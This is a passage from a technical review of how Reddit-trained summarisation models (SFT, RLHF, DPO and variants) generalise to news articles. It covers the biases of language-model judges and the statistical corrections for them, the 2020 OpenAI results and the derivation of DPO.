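A language model whose judgements of Reddit summaries match people's may not match them on news, where the criteria for a good summary differ. If the model's accuracy as a judge changes between datasets, the win rate can change even if the summaries are equally good.

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human judgments only on summaries of Reddit posts. For their news test, they replaced "forum post" with "news article" in the concise prompt and reported the win rates GPT-4 produced without comparing them with human judgments.

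Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgement on both datasets in two ways. First, they had it choose between pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had already compared. It matched the labellers' choice in 71.7% of the Reddit pairs and 65.5% of the news pairs, about as often as the labellers had agreed with each other (about 70% and 66%). This is the best evidence that GPT-4's judgement carries over to news, although the summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 models, not from the models Kirk and colleagues wanted to evaluate.

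Their second check used their own models' summaries, each paired with the reference summary. It covered only 25 texts from each dataset, with two people judging every pair. The last row below is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the problem of one-sided comparisons:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges with these win rates would agree if both chose at random. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. The values here follow from the published win rates and agreement rates.

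| | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Win rate, people | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

On news, GPT-4 agreed with people in 72% of comparisons for SFT and 74% for RLHF. Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed well with people, and raw agreement was slightly higher on news. But people preferred the reference in 70% of the news comparisons, so a judge that always chose the reference would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower on news for both models, and for SFT it showed agreement close to chance.

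The choice of judge also reverses the conclusion about transfer. When GPT-4 judged the summaries, the SFT model's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news and the RLHF model's fell by 16, so RLHF appeared to transfer much better. When people judged them, the SFT model's win rate fell by 10 points and the RLHF model's by 18. With 25 texts per dataset, each of these drops has a standard error of about 13 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. But the sample is also far too small to rule out that GPT-4 is unfairly harsh on SFT summaries of news.

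Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's judgements with people's only on question answering, where they tested transfer from the Reddit forum AskEngineers to the cooking forum AskCulinary. Three volunteers per forum each judged 60 pairs of answers. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking, while the volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. Kappa between GPT-5-nano and each volunteer was a modest 0.22 to 0.55, but the average between volunteers was only 0.25 to 0.30. For summaries, the researchers cited the two earlier studies, both of which had tested GPT-4. Their win rates on news therefore come from a judge they had not compared with people on any summaries.

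The researchers tested whether the judge was failing to penalise answers written in the wrong style. When asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, a model trained on AskEngineers explained that they soak up fat that could otherwise smoke and start a fire. The ordinary judge tended to accept such answers as helpful. The researchers then told GPT-5-nano to judge as a culinary critic and penalise engineering jargon as well as unhelpful answers. The win rate of the SFT model trained only on engineering answers fell from 60.1% to 57.1%, and that of the DPO model fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The win rate of a DPO model trained on cooking answers by Llama-3.3-70B rose by 3.5 points.

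The researchers concluded that the ordinary judge had partly hidden the loss in performance from moving to a new field. However, an SFT model trained on real AskCulinary answers also lost 3.5 points, even though it had no engineering habits to penalise. The new prompt asked for "a professional culinary persona", which forum users often lack and Llama-3.3-70B can easily imitate. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a bias towards polished writing. The researchers did not try an equivalent judge on news summaries, where it might have penalised a model for ending with a request for advice.

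A judge that sees one pair at a time also cannot detect repetition across summaries. One model from Karouzos and colleagues often began its news summaries with "The article discusses". Each summary was acceptable by itself, and the model's win rate was high.

### Length

Zarei and colleagues had four open models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, asking for summaries a tenth as long as the article. The articles were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four judges then compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, though winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers.

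Not all of this is bias, since a longer summary can hold more facts. One of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, typically wrote less than a quarter of the requested length, so it may have deserved to lose. The researchers then counted the words in each summary and sent it back for revision until it came within 10% of the target. The average difference in length between winners and losers shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

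A judge that favours longer summaries can make a generalisation gap look larger than it is. On Reddit, OpenAI's preference-trained models wrote longer summaries than the posters did, but on news the models' summaries were little more than half as long as the highlights. Such a judge will therefore overrate these models on Reddit and underrate them on news.

Forcing summaries to a set length works with models that follow instructions. A model fine-tuned only to summarise Reddit posts would probably ignore a request for 80 words, and repeated revision can change the content as well as the length. OpenAI's researchers instead corrected for length statistically in 2020, by fitting this equation to their labellers' choices on Reddit:

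log-odds that a beats b = s(a) − s(b) + c × log( length of a / length of b )

Each model has its own quality score s, and c measures how much length affects the choice. With the last term set to zero, the equation predicts how often a would win if both summaries were equally long. The correction reduced the preference-trained models' lead over the reference summaries but did not remove it. The same equation works with a language model's verdicts, but it can overcorrect because it also removes any credit for the additional facts in a longer summary.

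### Position

When the summaries were equally long, their order had a large effect on the judge's choice. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and made the judge pick a winner each time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

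All three main transfer studies randomised the order. This stops position from systematically favouring the model or the reference, but it does not remove the noise. If position decides a fraction f of the comparisons, the model wins half of those by luck, and the win rate becomes

observed win rate = (1 − f) × w + f / 2

where w is the win rate in the remaining comparisons. With f = 0.4, a win rate of 80% on Reddit appears as 68%, while one of 50% on news stays at 50%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. The real effect is probably smaller in transfer experiments, because Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of similar content and equal length by capable models, and a weak summary is easier to reject in either position.

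Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of judgements but shows which verdicts depend on position. The researcher can then count these as ties or leave them out. Letting the judge declare a tie requires fewer judgements, but by itself it made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, often because a judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but it chose the first summary even more often when ties were allowed.

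The best results came when the judges could call a tie, wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them, and judged informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency separately. This cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with separate judging alone. But the judges now called a tie in both orders in more than half of the comparisons and consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29%, so an experimenter would need many more articles to separate two similar models. Informativeness remained the least stable criterion, with 43% of verdicts inconsistent in the median setting, against 4% for fluency. This is a serious weakness for transfer experiments, because the main skill a summariser has to carry over to news is choosing the important facts. The study also had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the judges became more accurate.

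### Preference for machine-written text

A judge may favour its own writing, or machine writing in general. Such a preference would raise every trained model's win rate against reference summaries, because only the model's summary is machine-written.

*Blind to the Human Touch* tested nine small judges, most with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, on CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. The researchers kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words, asked the models for summaries of about 100 words, and ran each comparison in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even over one from a model with 1 billion parameters. The experiment had no human raters, so it is hard to tell how much of this preference was bias. The human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are often poor, and a fair judge might reject many of them too.

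Stronger judges do not always behave this way. Liu and colleagues' panel of five recent models preferred the human references on all five of their datasets, and so did people. The same models had written the competing summaries, but the researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own work. Zarei and colleagues tested for self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that served as both summariser and judge. With the article placed first and no ties allowed, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three models were. This result shows that self-preference is not always large, but one model is too few to show that it is rare.

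Comparing two trained models' outputs directly avoids having to compare machine writing with human writing. Kirk and colleagues found that it could also detect differences that the generalisation gap missed. On one instruction-following test, SFT and RLHF had similar gaps, but RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points on the unfamiliar data. However, a head-to-head win rate is purely relative, so a model can beat its rival on news even when both write bad summaries. It also doesn't correct for length if one model writes longer summaries.

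### Using several judges

Averaging several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. In Zarei and colleagues' study, kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.29 to 0.52 for individual comparisons, yet the judges ranked the four summarisers in broadly similar order. A single judge may therefore be enough to rank models that differ clearly, but it does not reliably identify the better of two summaries of the same article.

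A panel of judges helps only with errors that its members do not share. All four of Zarei and colleagues' judges favoured longer summaries, so their average did too. Liu and colleagues also asked their judges and human raters to score separate qualities. The human references scored higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but some models matched or beat them on coherence. Asking only which summary is better hides such differences. If a Reddit-trained model's win rate falls on news, readers cannot tell from that number alone whether the model missed the main facts or wrote in the wrong style.

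## From Reddit posts to news with human raters, 2020

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran the first large test of transfer from Reddit to news with human raters. Their human feedback model, trained only on Reddit posts, wrote better news summaries than a supervised model trained on Reddit and came close to a supervised model trained on news. The researchers concluded that human feedback models generalise "much better" than supervised ones, a somewhat stronger claim than their evidence supports.

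### Training on Reddit, testing on news

The main experiment used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers fine-tuned a supervised model on Reddit posts, trained a reward model of the same size, and then ran PPO for a million summaries. PPO needs no reference summaries, so it could also use posts whose own summaries were too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable. That gave 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as the supervised model was trained on.

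About 80 contractors worked on the project, according to an OpenAI blog post. OpenAI paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. Running PPO on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or most of a year on a single GPU.

For the transfer test, the researchers gave the Reddit-trained models a news article followed by "TL;DR:", the cue that had preceded every summary in training. These models saw no news summaries during fine-tuning or in the prompt, and they could read only about the first 512 tokens of an article. The comparison models, a supervised model trained on news and the pretrained models, had the advantage of reading up to 1,999 tokens. The researchers used the spare room in the pretrained models' prompts for example articles with good summaries.

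### Results on Reddit posts

For Reddit posts, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human feedback model's summaries to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that labellers would prefer the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's about 67% of the time.

The larger feedback model won about 70% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries. Length accounted for part of this, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the feedback models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

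Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger feedback model an overall score of 7 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters' summaries, which the supervised model had learned to imitate. The feedback model improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary contains.

Huang and colleagues later saw the same effect on Reddit, and their gains from RLHF grew with model size.

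### Ratings of news summaries

For news, labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. On the overall scale, 1 meant terrible, 4 meant okay but in need of significant improvement, and 7 meant excellent. The researchers did not use pairwise comparisons because the Reddit-trained models' summaries were only about half as long as the news-trained models', so a labeller choosing between the two would mostly have been deciding whether a short summary is better than a long one.

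A summary that contained anything absent from the article, however minor, could score at most 5 on the accuracy scale. This rule lowered the scores of the journalists' highlights, which often contained such additions.

Stiennon and colleagues reported these average overall ratings:

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 1.3B | 141 | 4.11 |
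| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Journalists' highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 fine-tuned on news, 11B | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

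Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with human feedback on Reddit scored 0.84 points higher than the one with only supervised training on Reddit. The model with supervised training on news scored 0.99 points above that same baseline, so human feedback on Reddit gave about 85% of the gain from supervised training on news. The small feedback model also beat the large supervised one, as it had on Reddit.

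Comparing the fine-tuned models with the pretrained ones helps to show what fine-tuning added. Supervised training on Reddit added little or nothing on news. The supervised model scored 0.15 points higher than the pretrained model at the smaller size and 0.19 points lower at the larger, though this comparison is a little unfair because the pretrained models had example summaries in their prompts. The feedback models had no examples in their prompts, but they still beat the pretrained models by 0.75 and 0.65 points. Pretraining on news can't explain that lead, because all these models had the same kind of pretraining.

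One randomly chosen article reported that an airline had removed a crying toddler and her parents from a plane. The summary from the large supervised model trained on Reddit said only that the family had to leave after the girl became unhappy about being moved to their laps. The labeller gave it 7 for accuracy but only 4 overall. The large feedback model's summary scored 6 overall. It added that the family said they were trying to calm the child and that the airline called its action justified.

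The small feedback model did worse on the same article. Its summary ended with "The incident was later determined to have been justified", which presents the airline's defence as an independent finding. The labeller gave the summary 4 for accuracy and 3 overall. So the small model was still unreliable on news after preference training, even though it was rated higher on average than any supervised model trained on Reddit.

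### How much of the result is length

From the small feedback model down the table, every increase in rating comes with an increase in length. This would be expected if labellers mainly rewarded coverage, and coverage did track the overall rating closely across models, while coherence was high for all of them. Rating summaries separately instead of in pairs did not remove the effect of length.

Stiennon and colleagues plotted average quality against length for T5 and the larger supervised and feedback models trained on Reddit. At similar lengths, the feedback model nearly matched T5. The feedback model's longer summaries also scored higher than its shorter ones, which suggested to the researchers that it would do better still if it wrote more. OpenAI went further in its blog post, saying that raters scored the larger feedback model's summaries higher than the highlights when length was controlled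 for.

That last claim depends on the length at which one makes the comparison. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's ratings, giving the average increase in rating for every 100 extra characters. The line predicts a rating at any other length:

predicted rating = average rating + slope × (new length − average length) / 100

The last two columns below apply this formula at the feedback model's average length and at the average length of the highlights.

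| Source of the news summaries | Slope per 100 characters | Rating at 175 characters | Rating at 314 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 0.38 | 4.59 | 5.12 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 0.87 | 5.25 | 6.46 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 0.37 | 4.94 | 5.45 |
| Journalists' highlights | 0.14 | 5.35 | 5.54 |
| T5 fine-tuned on news, 11B | 0.30 | 5.50 | 5.91 |
| First three sentences | 0.34 | 5.21 | 5.68 |

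At 314 characters, the feedback model is predicted to beat everything else, including the article's opening sentences, but at 175 characters it falls slightly behind the highlights and T5.

The prediction at 175 characters is more trustworthy than the one at 314. The lengths of the feedback model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above their average, and the model would rarely or never have written anything that long. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020), the smaller feedback model can only write summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The highlights varied much more in length, and 175 characters is only a little more than one standard deviation below their average. The relationship also can't stay linear as summaries get longer, because extra words add less once the main facts are covered and no rating can exceed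 7.

Both columns have a further problem, because the slopes come from comparing a model's longer summaries with its shorter ones, which are mostly about different articles. Articles that lead a model to write more may also be easier to summarise well, so forcing it to write 100 more characters about the same article might not raise its rating by as much.

The feedback model still leads the supervised model trained on Reddit after correcting for length. The lead would shrink from 0.84 to 0.66 points if both models' summaries were as long as the feedback model's, and to 0.42 if both were as short as the supervised model's. Length therefore explains between a fifth and a half of the lead. The feedback model also moves 0.31 points ahead of the supervised model trained on news when both write 175 characters.

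### The reward model on news

The feedback models could summarise news well only if the preferences they had learned from Reddit also suited news. To test this directly, the researchers had the reward models choose between pairs of news summaries that labellers had also compared. The supervised model trained on news had generated all of these summaries.

According to the paper's main text, the smaller reward model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The 62.4% is probably a mistake, since the appendix table gives 64.8% for the smaller model and 62.4% for the rule "choose the longer summary". The table below uses the appendix figures, alongside the results for pairs of Reddit summaries written by a supervised model of the same size.

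| Agreement with a labeller | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

The larger reward model agreed with labellers almost as often on news as on Reddit posts. Its agreement rate fell by only about 3 percentage points, and labellers also agreed with each other less often on news.

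But length also predicted the labellers' choices better on news. The larger reward model was 13 percentage points more accurate than the length rule on Reddit, but only 4 points more accurate on news. It also agreed with the length rule more often on news, in 65% of pairs compared with 60% on Reddit. A reward model that was worse at judging content on news could have kept its accuracy there by favouring long summaries.

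The larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether other labellers and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model and people both preferred it 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

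A smaller set of comparisons suggests that the reward model still measured more than length on news. At least three labellers judged each of these pairs, and their majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. The larger reward model matched the majority 80% of the time, and the length rule matched it 57.5% of the time. The standard errors are 6 and 8 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

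Some of what the reward models learned was specific to advice forums. The researchers took posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger one scored the original summary higher 74.5% of the time. Greater size therefore seems to have helped the reward model distinguish a good summary from a typical Reddit summary, which may be one reason the larger feedback model did better on news.

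### Whether feedback models generalise "much better"

A model can generalise better by writing better summaries of the new text or by losing less quality when it moves to that text. The ratings support the claim that the feedback model wrote better news summaries than the supervised model. They are much weaker evidence that it lost less quality, because it was already well ahead of the supervised model on Reddit and had more quality to lose. Compared with the reference summaries, the supervised model went from about level on Reddit to 1.13 points behind on news, and the feedback model went from clearly ahead to 0.29 points behind. The two sets of references differ in quality, so these changes do not measure the loss precisely.

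The supervised model also had worse training data. It learned from summaries that Reddit users had written under their posts, while labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for the feedback model. For a fair test, the same labellers would have had to spend the same time writing good summaries to train a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said that such a baseline would have cost too much.

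The missing baseline matters because the supervised models were about as good as their examples. The one trained on Reddit roughly matched the posters' summaries, and the one trained on news scored 5.40, compared with 5.54 for the highlights it learned from. Better examples might have raised the Reddit-trained model's ratings on both kinds of text. The experiment therefore shows that human feedback transferred better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not whether it transfers better than imitating excellent ones.

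The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection in *on learning to summarize* (2020). As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the same people judged the final summaries and supplied the preferences that trained the feedback model. The models it beat had not been trained on any data from those people. It would be unsurprising if a model trained on someone's taste pleased that person more than other models did, on news as well as on Reddit.

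The ratings partly resolve this. The four highest-rated sources of news summaries were the opening sentences, T5, the highlights and the supervised model trained on news, and none of them was based on the labellers' choices. The labellers' taste was also not very unusual, since they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But the researchers had trained the labellers to apply the researchers' definition of a good summary, so this agreement is not independent support. Shared taste could still account for some of the 0.84-point lead over the supervised model trained on Reddit, and measuring how much would require ratings from new people.

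NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, published its referees' comments under the title *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). On the news results, one referee wrote that preferences "may be more transferable than supervised examples", while another concluded that training on the target kind of text was still necessary. The second conclusion seems too strong for models of equal size, because the difference was 0.15 points and reverses when length is held equal. T5's higher rating doesn't settle the question, because T5 was also larger and had a different design.

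A third referee noted that the first three sentences of an article scored up to one point higher than the models' summaries, and asked whether the models were ineffective or the dataset was unsuitable. The dataset is probably the bigger problem, since copying the opening works unusually well on news but worked poorly on Reddit.

The researchers tested transfer only to news, which the models had already seen in pretraining. OpenAI was more cautious about new domains in the model card than in the paper. It said nobody should use the model on other kinds of text without testing it on them first, and it expected more variable results on product reviews, search results and longer documents. Labellers had given 7% of the smaller feedback model's summaries an accuracy score of 4 or less, and OpenAI expected that share to rise on unfamiliar text.

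## DPO and PPO on news articles, 2023

OpenAI's 2020 models were trained with a separate reward model, which scored news summaries almost as well as Reddit ones. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so its results might not carry over to news in the same way. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested a DPO model and a PPO model, both trained on the Reddit data, on news articles. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above the journalists' highlights in 36% of comparisons, and the PPO model's in 26%. The DPO model therefore transferred at least as well as this PPO model, which was probably weak. In later experiments, a DPO model was worse than an ordinary reward model at scoring unfamiliar text, though that is a different skill from summarising it.

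### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It turns this objective into a loss on preference pairs in three steps.

The first step finds the model that maximises the objective for a given reward r. For a text x, it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible summaries, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best model because the objective for any model π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π and π* are identical.

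Suppose the reference model can write only two summaries of a post. It writes summary a, with a reward of 1, 20% of the time and summary b, with a reward of 0, 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the weight of a is 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and the weight of b is 0.8, so their sum, Z, is 2.28. The optimal model writes a 65% of the time and b 35%.

For real summaries nobody can calculate Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens. The second step avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

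r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.59 for a and −0.41 for b. Each is 0.41 below the true reward, and β log Z equals that difference.

The third step substitutes this expression into the loss for training a reward model, −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ). Both summaries are of the same text, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the labeller preferred a:

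loss = −log σ( β log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) )

The program calculates the loss from only four probabilities, one for each summary under each of the two models. At the start of training the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. For the optimal model in the example, the difference is exactly 1 and the loss is 0.31.

The implicit reward is β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is positive if training has made a summary more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

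DPO's updates are larger when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly, and they shrink as the ranking improves. A simpler loss without this weighting produced summaries of Reddit posts that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form, differing only by a constant for each text. In theory, DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimal model. But the proof concerns a model that is optimal for every text, and comparisons of Reddit summaries directly constrain a model only on Reddit posts. How the model summarises a news article depends on how the network generalises, which the derivation does not cover.

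### One network that writes and scores

RLHF produces two networks, a reward model and a PPO model, and they can generalise differently. The reward model may score news summaries accurately while the PPO model writes them badly, because PPO trained it only on Reddit posts. The finished PPO model doesn't use the reward model when it summarises an article. A researcher who wants to use the reward model on news has to apply it again, for example through best-of-N sampling or further training on news articles.

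DPO trains a single network that writes the summaries and, compared with its reference model, also scores them. There is no separate reward model that could transfer to news articles better or worse than the network does. If Reddit training distorts the probabilities that the network gives to news summaries, it also distorts the scores. However, the network cannot learn to exploit the errors of a separate reward model.

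PPO can also learn from Reddit posts that have no human comparisons, because the reward model scores the summaries that the model in training writes for them. DPO learns only from pairs of summaries that labellers compared, and in this experiment other models had written those summaries.

### The test on CNN/DailyMail

DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, a version of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) that another group had fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Rafailov and colleagues tested the finished models on CNN/DailyMail at temperatures 0 and 0.25, which had worked best on Reddit, so they did not tune the temperature on news. GPT-4 judged each summary against the reference.

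| Win rate against the reference summary | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, each method's best temperature | about 61% | about 57% |
| News, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |
| Generalisation gap at temperature 0 | 25 points | 31 points |

Both models did much worse against journalists' highlights than against Reddit users' summaries. DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 percentage points on Reddit to 10 on news. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates imply that DPO would beat PPO in 54% of direct comparisons on Reddit and 62% on news. The Reddit figure matches the result when GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries directly, though with DPO at temperature 0.25.

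The researchers did not report how many news articles they used, so the standard error depends on an assumption:

| Articles per method | Standard error of the 10-point lead on news | Lead divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 1.5 |
| 250 | 4.1 points | 2.4 |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 3.4 |

With a few hundred articles, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models summarised the same articles, the true standard error is probably a little smaller, because an article with poor highlights helps both models.

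The difference between the generalisation gaps is much less certain because it combines four win rates. With 500 texts per win rate, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 4.3 points. The test is fair evidence that this DPO model wrote better news summaries than this PPO model, as judged by GPT-4, but weak evidence that its win rate fell less between Reddit posts and news articles. The results at temperature 0.25 add little evidence because they come from the same two trained models.

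Rafailov and colleagues called the result "initial evidence" that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and listed DPO's behaviour on unfamiliar data among the questions that needed more comprehensive study.

### The missing baseline and the weak one

The news test did not include the SFT model from which both methods started, so it cannot show whether preference training improved the news summaries. If the SFT model would have won 20% of its comparisons, both methods helped, but if it would have won 30%, DPO helped and PPO did harm. Good results on Reddit do not settle this, since all six DPO and PPO summaries of Reddit posts in the paper contain a question, such as "How can I relax?", and that habit is useless on news.

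The PPO model was probably not a strong example of its kind. It won about 57% of its comparisons on Reddit, while OpenAI's larger feedback model had won about 70% with human judges in 2020. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline, their best PPO model won nearly 80%, though at 6.9 billion parameters it was only slightly larger than GPT-J. Part of the difference comes from their judge, GPT-3.5, which they asked to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence, but the judge probably doesn't explain all 23 points.

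PPO is sensitive to implementation details. For example, a reward model learns to score a summary only at the special token that marks its end, so its score for a summary without that token is meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also taught the model to finish within the length limit. Even with these details, two of their PPO runs with a 1-billion-parameter model ended with win rates below 20%, so a comparison based on one PPO run can mislead. Rafailov and colleagues also had trouble with PPO on chat replies, where they could not find a prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model beat the pretrained model.

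The researchers had barely tuned DPO either, so its results may also understate what the method can do. DPO's ease of use is a real advantage if most people who try PPO end up with a mediocre model, but it does not show that DPO learns preferences that transfer better.

A later experiment reversed the order. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) introduced DR-PO, a variant of online reinforcement learning in which the model often starts from part of a summary in the dataset instead of from nothing. The researchers tested it against DPO and PPO on CNN/DailyMail without training any of the three on news, again with GPT-4 as judge:

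| Training method | Win rate on news | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.0% | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| PPO | 8.5% | 23.6 | 18.6 |
| DR-PO | 12.0% | 29.5 | 22.9 |
| SFT on news | 10.5% | 25.6 | 20.0 |

PPO's 2.5-point lead is almost as large in odds as DPO's 10-point lead in 2023, because the win rates are so low. PPO's odds of beating the highlights were 1.5 times DPO's, while in 2023 DPO's odds were 1.6 times PPO's. With 500 articles, the 2.5-point lead would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Even the model trained on news won only 10.5% of its comparisons, so this test was much harder than the 2023 one and the two studies' win rates are not comparable. Together, the studies do not establish a stable ranking of DPO and PPO on news.

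### Length of the summaries and of the articles

Summary length could also explain part of DPO's lead in 2023. Rafailov and colleagues did not report how long the news summaries were. GPT-4 judged them using the concise prompt, which was also the prompt used when DPO beat PPO on Reddit. In two of the three pairs of Reddit summaries printed in the paper, DPO's summary is clearly shorter, and GPT-4 criticised one of the PPO summaries as repetitive.

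If the PPO model was also wordier on news, the prompt may have favoured DPO. But it could instead have favoured PPO, because Reddit-trained models tend to write too little about news articles. When Huang and colleagues compared PPO with SFT at similar summary lengths on Reddit, PPO did better at every length, although its win rate also rose as summaries got longer.

In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) examined article length instead. They introduced DRDO, which first trains a reward model, then trains the language model on the preference pairs while teaching it to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores. They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small instruction-following model, on the Reddit data with DRDO and with DPO, and tested both versions on 1,000 news articles with GPT-4o as judge.

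DRDO beat DPO in about 80% of direct comparisons. The researchers grouped the articles by length into 50-token bins and found that DPO's win rate tended to fall, and DRDO's to rise, as articles got longer. They treated length as a measure of how far an article was from the training data, and concluded that DRDO handles unfamiliar text better.

The trend is weaker evidence against DPO than it appears. The win rates came from comparing the two models' summaries with each other, so one model's rate had to fall if the other's rose. DPO's summaries may have been just as good on long articles as on short ones, while DRDO's improved. The bins were also small. If there were 20 of equal size, each would hold 50 articles, and a win rate of 80% would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. Nath and colleagues show the trend only as a plot. Long articles are less like Reddit posts, but they are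 also harder to summarise, and a model could do worse on them for that reason alone.

DRDO's advantage over DPO looks much smaller when each is compared with the human references. GPT-4o preferred the references to DPO's summaries 58.5% of the time and to DRDO's 52.8% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that DRDO would beat DPO in about 56% of direct comparisons, far below the observed 80%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was given the human reference as a guide when it compared the two models directly, so it may have rewarded similarity to the reference.

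The paper's text also contradicts these figures, stating that GPT-4o narrowly preferred the generated summaries. The table is probably right, because reversing it would make DPO the best method against the references, and the researchers conclude the opposite. If the table is right, the DPO model won about 41% of its comparisons on news. The study did not include a PPO model, so it can't be used to compare DPO with PPO.

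### Implicit and explicit reward models on unfamiliar data

Win rates measure how well a DPO model writes summaries. Researchers can also test how well it judges them, by calculating its implicit reward for two summaries and checking whether the one people preferred scores higher. In this comparison, an ordinary reward model, which outputs a score directly, is called explicit.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models on the same preference data. They tested five shifts between training and test data. In three, they trained on one dataset of chat or instruction-following answers and tested on five other datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The fourth kept the prompts the same but took the answers from a different language model. The fifth kept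 the task the same but moved from Reddit posts to news.

The implicit reward model was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the explicit one across the five shifts, and at worst 7 points less accurate. The table below covers the three shifts between datasets. Each figure is an average over the three training sets.

| Language model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
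|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
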